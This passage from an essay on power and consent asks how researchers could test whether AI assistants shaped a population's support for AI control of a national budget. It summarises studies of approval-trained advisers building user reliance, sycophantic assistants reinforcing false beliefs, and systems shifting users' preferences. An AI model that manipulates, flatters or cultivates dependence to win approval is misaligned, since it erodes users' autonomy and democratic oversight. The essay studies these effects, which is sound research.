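Private dissent refutes only the claims it bears on. A tenant may joke that his landlord is a thief and still believe that God intended some families to own land. The joke shows that he doesn't think this landlord is fair, but he may still think it natural that there are landlords. Lukes argued against Scott that the same person can both pretend and believe. Researchers therefore need to specify which belief they think power has produced and look for dissent from that belief.

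Private talk can also mislead. People show off to their friends, and someone who boasts of despising the boss may quite like him. Villagers may also be guarded with a researcher, because they cannot know who will read the notes.

Scott's own thesis is harder to refute than the one he attacked. According to Lukes, Scott followed a general rule of interpreting compliance as tactics. If a researcher heard only approval in the tavern, someone applying the rule could reply that the tenants did not trust the researcher and that the real hidden transcript was somewhere more private. Dahl found the same regress among believers in secret rulers, except that here it is dissent that can always be placed further out of sight. Lukes objected that the rule assumes the answer, and asked, "What about all the unwise peasants?" *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) praises Scott's 1990 book but describes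 it as less empirical than his earlier work.

Scott named some exceptions, which help make his view testable. He allowed that subordinates may come to accept their position if they have a prospect of rising out of it, or if they have nowhere to talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. He also suggested that brutality makes sincere belief less likely, since people forced to obey do not need to persuade themselves that they have a good reason to. If so, we can learn little from his findings about milder arrangements. He thought his view was supported by studies of working-class values in liberal democracies, including Paul Willis's account of English working-class schoolchildren who protected themselves with cynicism. Lukes replied that evidence of pretence in some places does not rule out shaped wants in others. He noted that Scott had accepted that Gaventa's valley offered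 support for both the strong and the weak theory.

### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Crenson, Gaventa and Scott used overlapping methods. They compared places, watched what happened when power weakened, traced how the powerful affected the powerless, or listened to what people said when the powerful could not hear them. No method settles much alone, because silence has several possible causes and each method can distinguish only some of them. The table below lists what we would expect to find under each cause.

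| Why people are quiet | What they say in private | What happens when the power weakens | What similar people do where that power is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have learned to believe in the arrangement | They approve of it | Approval fades slowly as they hear other views | They want something else |
| They think it inevitable | They dislike it but propose nothing | They begin to make demands once change looks possible | They demand changes |
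| They are afraid | They attack it | They protest soon after they feel safe | They make the same complaints openly |
| They get something in return | They mention the price and say it is worth paying | They stay quiet as long as the benefit lasts | They are quiet only where the benefit is as good |
| They agree with it for reasons of their own | They approve of it | Little changes | They often approve as well |

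Listening to what people say in private is the best way to identify fear, and often the easiest place to start. It cannot distinguish people whose beliefs power has formed from people who simply agree, since both approve of the arrangement even among friends. To separate them, a researcher has to compare places or wait for power to weaken. Comparisons are hard to interpret, as the jobs reply to Crenson showed, because places that differ in who has power usually differ in other ways too.

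Tracing the mechanism guards against a mistake that the other methods allow, which is to assume that people who sincerely believe in their own subordination must have learned that belief from their superiors. Lukes sets Scott's cunning slaves beside those of the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who in his history of morals imagined the slaves of the Roman Empire recasting their weakness as the virtue of humility. Nietzsche's account was a polemic, not a set of findings. But if something like it happened, slaves who praised humility in private would have been sincere, and free people elsewhere would have had other values, even though the masters had not shaped the slaves' beliefs. Only evidence of what the masters did, such as the sermons they paid for or the books they banned, could show whether they had shaped those beliefs.

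The three researchers each lacked part of this evidence. Crenson had a good comparison and a mechanism, but his 51-city test relied on what political leaders said. Gaventa had a long history and a mechanism, but came to think he might have missed what people kept from him. Scott had plenty of private talk, but the societies he drew on were so numerous and so harsh that he had little to compare them with.

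Suppose a researcher wanted a better test in a town where one mining company owns most of the houses and nobody objects to its rents. She could start by listening to how people talk about the rents in bars and kitchens, after writing down that she would drop the idea that the company had shaped their wants if they called the rents robbery. If they defended the rents, she could ask people in a similar town with many landlords what a fair rent was. If they named a much lower figure, she could look for lessons about rent in the company's newspaper and schools, and check whether families who had arrived recently were less satisfied than those who had grown up there. Each step could show that she was wrong, but she would be relying throughout on people whom the company had not reached, who may be hard to find where everyone consults the same AI systems.

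## What could refute the claim when AI shaped the consensus

It is hard to find people whom AI has not reached, but researchers can run experiments that were impossible in a company town like Gary, where nobody could have replaced US Steel for a random half of the residents. An AI company can switch a random half of its users to a different assistant overnight, and it may still have a record of what the old one told them.

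Suppose parliament in the budget case orders the AI firms to cooperate with an independent research team. The team wants to know whether the assistants formed the citizens' support for AI control, and promises to publish whatever it finds.

### Changing what the assistants say

The team could begin by recruiting volunteers, choosing half of them by lottery, and paying that half to go without an AI assistant for a year. Because the lottery decides who is in each half, the difference in their support for AI control estimates Dahl's measure, M, for one year of advice. It does not estimate the effect of the previous five years, because both halves lived through them.

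Another experiment lets everyone keep an assistant but randomly varies its stance. One group's assistant favours AI control, a second group's favours returning the money to ministers, and a third group's presents both cases. If assistants can shape opinion on this subject, the groups' views should diverge. Most of the information would come from the second group, because 90% of citizens already support AI control and the first group has little room to become more supportive.

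Researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind. Lazar cites a 2023 finding by Jakesch and colleagues that people who write with a politically opinionated language model come to share some of its opinions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how much partisan hostility people saw in their feeds. People who saw more rated themselves about 5 points angrier while using the feed, and people who saw less rated themselves about 5 points less angry. The researchers could no longer detect either change after the experiment ended.

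The team needs enough participants to detect small effects, since even a small effect on each person can decide a close vote. If opinion is evenly split, it takes about 100 people in each group to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but about 39,000 to detect a difference of one point. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A trial with a few hundred people that found no effect could rule out a large one, but not one of two or three points.

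The experiment also raises an ethical problem, because a team that hands out slanted assistants is itself trying to change what people want. It should ask for consent and explain the slant afterwards. Participants who know that their assistant may be slanted will probably be wary, so the experiment may understate the effect of an unannounced slant.

The team could also test, as Geuss proposes, whether people would keep a belief if they knew how they had come by it. It would randomly assign households to three groups. The first would learn how the firms chose the assistants' advice on the budget, the second would get a leaflet about road safety, and the third would learn that the same firms slanted their advice on holiday bookings. If support for AI control falls as much in the third group as in the first, people are probably punishing the firms rather than reconsidering the budget.

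### Reading the records and staging challenges

None of these experiments can show what the assistants did during the five years in which support rose, so the team needs the firms' records. It could sample conversations from each month, rate how strongly the answers favoured AI control, and compare the ratings with monthly opinion polls to see which changed first. Even if the answers changed first, something else, such as an unusually good budget, could have caused both changes.

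The training records matter too, because a firm can slant its assistants without instructing them to. Even if its instructions never mentioned public spending, rewarding the answers users liked best could have taught the assistants to praise an arrangement that users already found comforting.

The republican charge of domination depends on facts about control, so a staged challenge can test it. Lazar holds that people subject to power should be able to contest decisions, and that those who exercise it should face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct. To see whether this works in practice, the team could ask ordinary citizens to file 100 complaints about spending decisions, 50 documenting real errors and 50 baseless. The operators must not know which complaints come from the team, or they could handle those more carefully. If they correct 45 of the real errors and reject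 most of the baseless complaints, the complaints procedure works.

Citizens could have a good complaints procedure, such as a tribunal that corrects pension payments, and still be unable to put ministers back in charge of the budget. The team does not need an experiment to know that a challenge to the whole arrangement would fail, because the means of reversing it have lapsed.

### Predictions written down first

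People might support the arrangement because the assistants shaped what they want, because good results convinced them, or because they resigned themselves to something they could not change. Before collecting data, the team writes down what it would expect to find if each explanation were true.

| Test | The assistants formed the wants | Good results convinced people | People resigned themselves |
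|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold assistants from a random group for a year | Support falls in that group | Support stays level | Support stays level while the arrangement looks permanent |
| Give random groups assistants that lean different ways | Opinion follows the assistant | Opinion moves little | Opinion moves little |
| Disclose how firms chose the advice | Support falls, if people object to the method | Support stays level | Support stays level |
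| Read logs and training records | Answers leaned before opinion moved | Answers were balanced, or leaned only after opinion had moved | Support rose mainly after the means of reversal lapsed |
| Stage a challenge and publicise its success | Support changes little at first | Support changes little | People begin to make demands |

If good results explain the support, it should also have grown fastest where services improved most. If it grew just as fast in a region where hospital queues lengthened, good results are a poor explanation.

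The predictions need numerical thresholds. For example, the team might decide that opinion "follows the assistant" if, after six months, support for AI control is at least 10 percentage points higher among users of the assistant that favours AI control than among users of the one that favours ministers. The team should also say whether the gap must still be there six months later.

Without a written commitment, either side could explain away an unwelcome result. If opinion does not follow the new assistants, a critic can say that the old ones shaped people too deeply for a few months of different advice to matter. If opinion does follow them, a defender can say that people heard new arguments and sensibly changed their minds. Either explanation could be true, so each side should say beforehand how likely it thinks its own is.

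### From 20% to 68%, or to 6%

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistants formed the citizens' wants, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each new piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

She starts with the silence, which again has a 95% chance if the assistants formed people's wants and a 90% chance if they did not, so it barely moves her estimate:

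0.25 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.264, a probability of about 21%

Next she considers the experiment with assistants that lean different ways. She thinks opinion would follow the assistant with probability 80% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. If the team then finds that opinion does follow the assistant, she calculates:

0.264 × (0.80 / 0.10) ≈ 2.11, a probability of about 68%

If opinion does not follow the assistant, she uses the chances of that result, which are 20% and 90%:

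0.264 × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 0.059, a probability of about 6%

The claim is falsifiable for her because she has accepted in advance that one result would nearly make her give it up. She also cannot expect the experiment to favour her suspicion on balance. Before it begins, she sees about a 25% chance of the result that would raise her estimate to 68%, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is the 21% she started with.

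The 10% is the easiest of her figures to challenge. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that conversation with AI can shift opinion considerably, so people might follow a slanted new assistant even if their old one had always been fair. If she raises the 10% to 40%, she would be only about 35% confident after finding that opinion follows the assistant. The experiment is good evidence that assistants can form opinion on the budget, but weaker evidence that they did.

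The records can help fill that gap. Suppose she thinks the team has a 90% chance of finding that the answers leaned before opinion moved if the assistants formed people's wants, and a 20% chance if they did not. Starting from 68%, finding the lean would raise her estimate to about 90%, and finding no lean would return it to 21%. She can multiply the probabilities for separate pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent under each explanation, so two polls of the same people a week apart should not count twice.

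Even at 90%, her conclusion would only be about what caused the consensus. If randomly assigned groups received health assistants with different views on vaccination, their vaccination rates would probably follow the assistants' views, but we would not call the people who got accurate advice subjugated. To show a wrong in the budget case, she would also need evidence that the assistants manipulated people, that the arrangement harms them, or that people cannot check it. Without such evidence, Williams's principle would only stop the arrangement's defenders from citing people's support for it. An estimate of 6% would not clear the arrangement either, because republicans would still object that citizens cannot take back control of the budget.

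### An adviser that can only talk

Experiments that last months may miss effects that build up over years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical account of how this could happen with an AI adviser that can only talk. Someone who is able to ignore each piece of advice may still get out of the habit of doing so, which means an adviser that people are free to ignore may be less safe than it seems. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later she cannot find the way without the assistant, though she still wants to go to the same places.

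Oberman writes ε (epsilon) for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and gives a rule for how it changes from one round of advice to the next:

ε(next round) = (1 − δ) × ε(now) + η × (1 − ε(now))

Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds it. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. The last term multiplies η by the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. If η is 0.1 and reliance does not fade, it goes from 0 to 10% and then to 19%. If δ is 0.05 and every message has an η of 0.1, reliance levels off at two thirds.

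He measures a person's loss as the difference between what she could have achieved alone at the start and what she can achieve now, both judged by her initial wants. In his simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Alone she would always choose the hard task, but the adviser steers her to the easy one. If she follows its advice 30% of the time, she can count on only 0.7 per round.

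Oberman also considers a kind adviser that always recommends what she would have done anyway. She gets the full 1 each round, and his measure of loss is zero. But the amount she can guarantee is still 0.7, because the adviser could change its recommendations and she would follow them 30% of the time. He takes this idea from Pettit and quantifies it.

An adviser can build reliance without a hidden plan. Oberman assumes that training rewards the adviser for users' approval, and that people who already rely on an adviser rate the same answer higher. In his example, a reliance-building message is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval by 0.1 in the round when the adviser sends it. It also raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before.

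If the adviser sends the message that builds reliance at the start of a 15-round session, it gains about 0.097 in approval over the 14 later rounds, which is less than it loses by sending the message. In a 16-round session it gains about 0.102, which is more than it loses. The best strategy for winning approval is therefore never to build reliance in 15 rounds but to do so in 16, even though the adviser and its reward are the same. These numbers follow from values Oberman chose, and he does not claim that real assistants change their behaviour at the sixteenth message.

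The research team should therefore be wary of checks on single answers. Oberman proves that, under his assumptions, verifying a limit on influence once, at launch, cannot guarantee much, because reliance keeps growing as the conversation continues. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and a fixed cap on reliance limits how much control the person can lose, but neither undoes what the adviser has already steered her into. The team could test this account by randomly assigning people to an assistant with a long memory, trained to win approval over months, or to one trained to win approval within a short session and then reset. If reliance grew equally in both groups, the incentive Oberman describes would not explain the growth.

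His model does not cover changes in what people want, Lukes's third dimension of power, which he leaves to future work. He matches Dahl's idea of power to the share of behaviour that follows advice, and Bachrach and Baratz's to the shrinking of what a person can guarantee. In the budget case, the model could describe a citizen who would prefer ministers but has stopped overruling her assistant. It could not describe the retired nurse if her assistant has changed what she wants. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, like a driver who guesses from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road.

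### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts seldom show what someone values, they mostly looked for the *potential* for these distortions, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user asks it to make moral judgements for her.

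To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations. More than 95% of the main model's ratings in a test set fell within one severity level of a human's. It rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for distorting beliefs. There were signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. The potential for any of the three distortions was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A conversation about who should run the national budget would probably count as society and culture.

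The researchers found that the assistant distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing too much with what users already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. Users often built on this agreement and returned with stronger claims. In some conversations they developed theories of persecution in which every event confirmed the plot. This complicates the research team's question about timing, because an assistant can echo an opinion and strengthen it in the same conversation. The team would have to track how views changed within conversations as well as from month to month.

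Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and the pattern held across subjects. The share was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted or made judgements against their own values. In those conversations users often expressed regret, for example by writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me".

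So people approved of some conversations that misled them, as long as they did not notice. This supports the suspicion that the nurse's good opinion of her assistant is weak evidence that it advised her well. It does not show that assistants mislead people because people like it, since users choose whether to rate, they rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

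The researchers stress that distortion can leave no signs in a conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant, and someone with a false belief may never discover it. They therefore treat their counts of actual distortion as a likely lower bound. This is reasonable, but it does not justify a critic in assuming any true figure she likes.

They also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and that companies use to train assistants. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the answer the model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The team in the budget case could run the same test on questions about public spending. If the firms' preference models consistently gave higher scores to answers favouring AI control,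 that would explain a slant that no manager had ordered.

Among the rated interactions in the study, the share with potential for distortion rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released new models. Without random assignment, the researchers could not tell from the records whether the cause was the new models, a change in who was leaving ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in Claude.

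### Whose wants are the yardstick?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues modelled changing wants in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), before Oberman set the subject aside. In their model, an AI system influences someone's wants if those wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This is a version of the relevant counterfactual, and the team's experiment in withholding assistants is an attempt to observe it.

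In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores 100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three, so over three or more exposures, a system that maximizes the total, with each exposure judged by Bob's wants at the time, should convert him. As in Oberman's example, influence benefits the system once the relationship is long enough, but here Bob's wants have changed and he will honestly report that he is satisfied.

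Carroll and colleagues show that judging everything by a person's initial wants, as Oberman does, can also go wrong. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and draw him back if he begins to have doubts, which they call "reward lock-in". They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

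They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wants an AI system should serve. Each either allowed influence that people could reasonably object to or was so cautious that the system might have to do nothing. One of their own proposals is that a system should act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would find at least as good as having no system. In the budget case, a citizen who first wanted ministers in charge and later came to support AI control would have to approve of the assistants' influence both before and after she changed her mind. This standard might rule out a good deal of honest education.

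Carroll and colleagues also found that changing the story can change our judgement of an example while the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the system plays Bob opera instead of conspiracy videos, and he hates the first evening but loves every one after that. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would consider this a kindness. So we can use the mathematics to describe how the system changed Bob, but we can't tell from it whether the system should have changed him.

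In the budget case, this casts doubt on the poll from five years earlier, when half the country did not support AI control. Some of those people may have had good reasons, but others may have wrongly believed that the AI systems would close their local hospital. If an honest assistant corrected that mistake, a measure of loss based on what they originally wanted would count the correction as damage.

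Many citizens may have had no settled view. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on psychology and economics to argue that people often form preferences through the interactions that are supposed to reveal them. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values, and these can conflict. A citizen might want less to worry about this week and still value self-government, so a poll could get different answers depending on whether it asked about convenience or democracy. Neither answer would be false, so a researcher who treats one as the baseline has to explain why.

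### When everyone has been exposed

Researchers can still vary what the assistants say in a country where everyone uses one. This improves on the case that Bachrach and Baratz conceded in 1968, in which the whole community shares a consensus. But the results will be harder to interpret, because volunteers who give up their assistants still talk to relatives who use them and read newspapers that journalists wrote with AI. Comparing these volunteers with those who keep their assistants will therefore probably understate how much the assistants affect the country. Researchers could reduce this problem by withholding assistants from whole towns chosen by lottery, but those towns would still get national news.

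The team must also decide how long to wait. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of one conversation faded within months, but five years of daily advice may form habits that last much longer. People may also have lost the ability to follow public finance without help. Oberman notes that such skills fade with disuse, although his model assumes they stay the same. If support for AI control holds steady for a year in a town without assistants, the citizens may have had good reasons for it, or a year may have been too short. Suppose the observer who had reached 21% thinks support would hold for a year with probability 70% if the assistants formed people's wants and 90% if they did not. Seeing it hold lowers her estimate only to about 17%.

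Polling is another weak point if AI systems write the questions, conduct the interviews and summarise the answers. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people what they want can change what they say they want. For example, people are more likely to choose a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. An AI interviewer could introduce this kind of slant into millions of interviews. The team could have both sides agree on the wording, and could collect the answers on paper. It should also have people check a random sample of the logs by hand, because an AI model that shares the assistants' training may not detect their slant. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to rate Claude's conversations, so their comparison with human ratings matters for the same reason.

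The researchers themselves have probably used assistants for years. Oberman makes a similar point about institutions meant to limit an adviser's influence, since their staff take its advice too. One safeguard is to include researchers who disagree about the arrangement and let each side propose a result that would change its mind. Foreign researchers could help if they use different assistants.

Several of these difficulties would be smaller if the country had prepared for them while support was still at 50%, by keeping the logs, saving copies of each year's assistants, running regular polls on paper and giving randomly chosen towns assistants from different makers. If the firms have since deleted the records, some claims about those five years may be impossible to test. The lack of a test would not make those claims true, and investigators could still ask who ordered the deletion.
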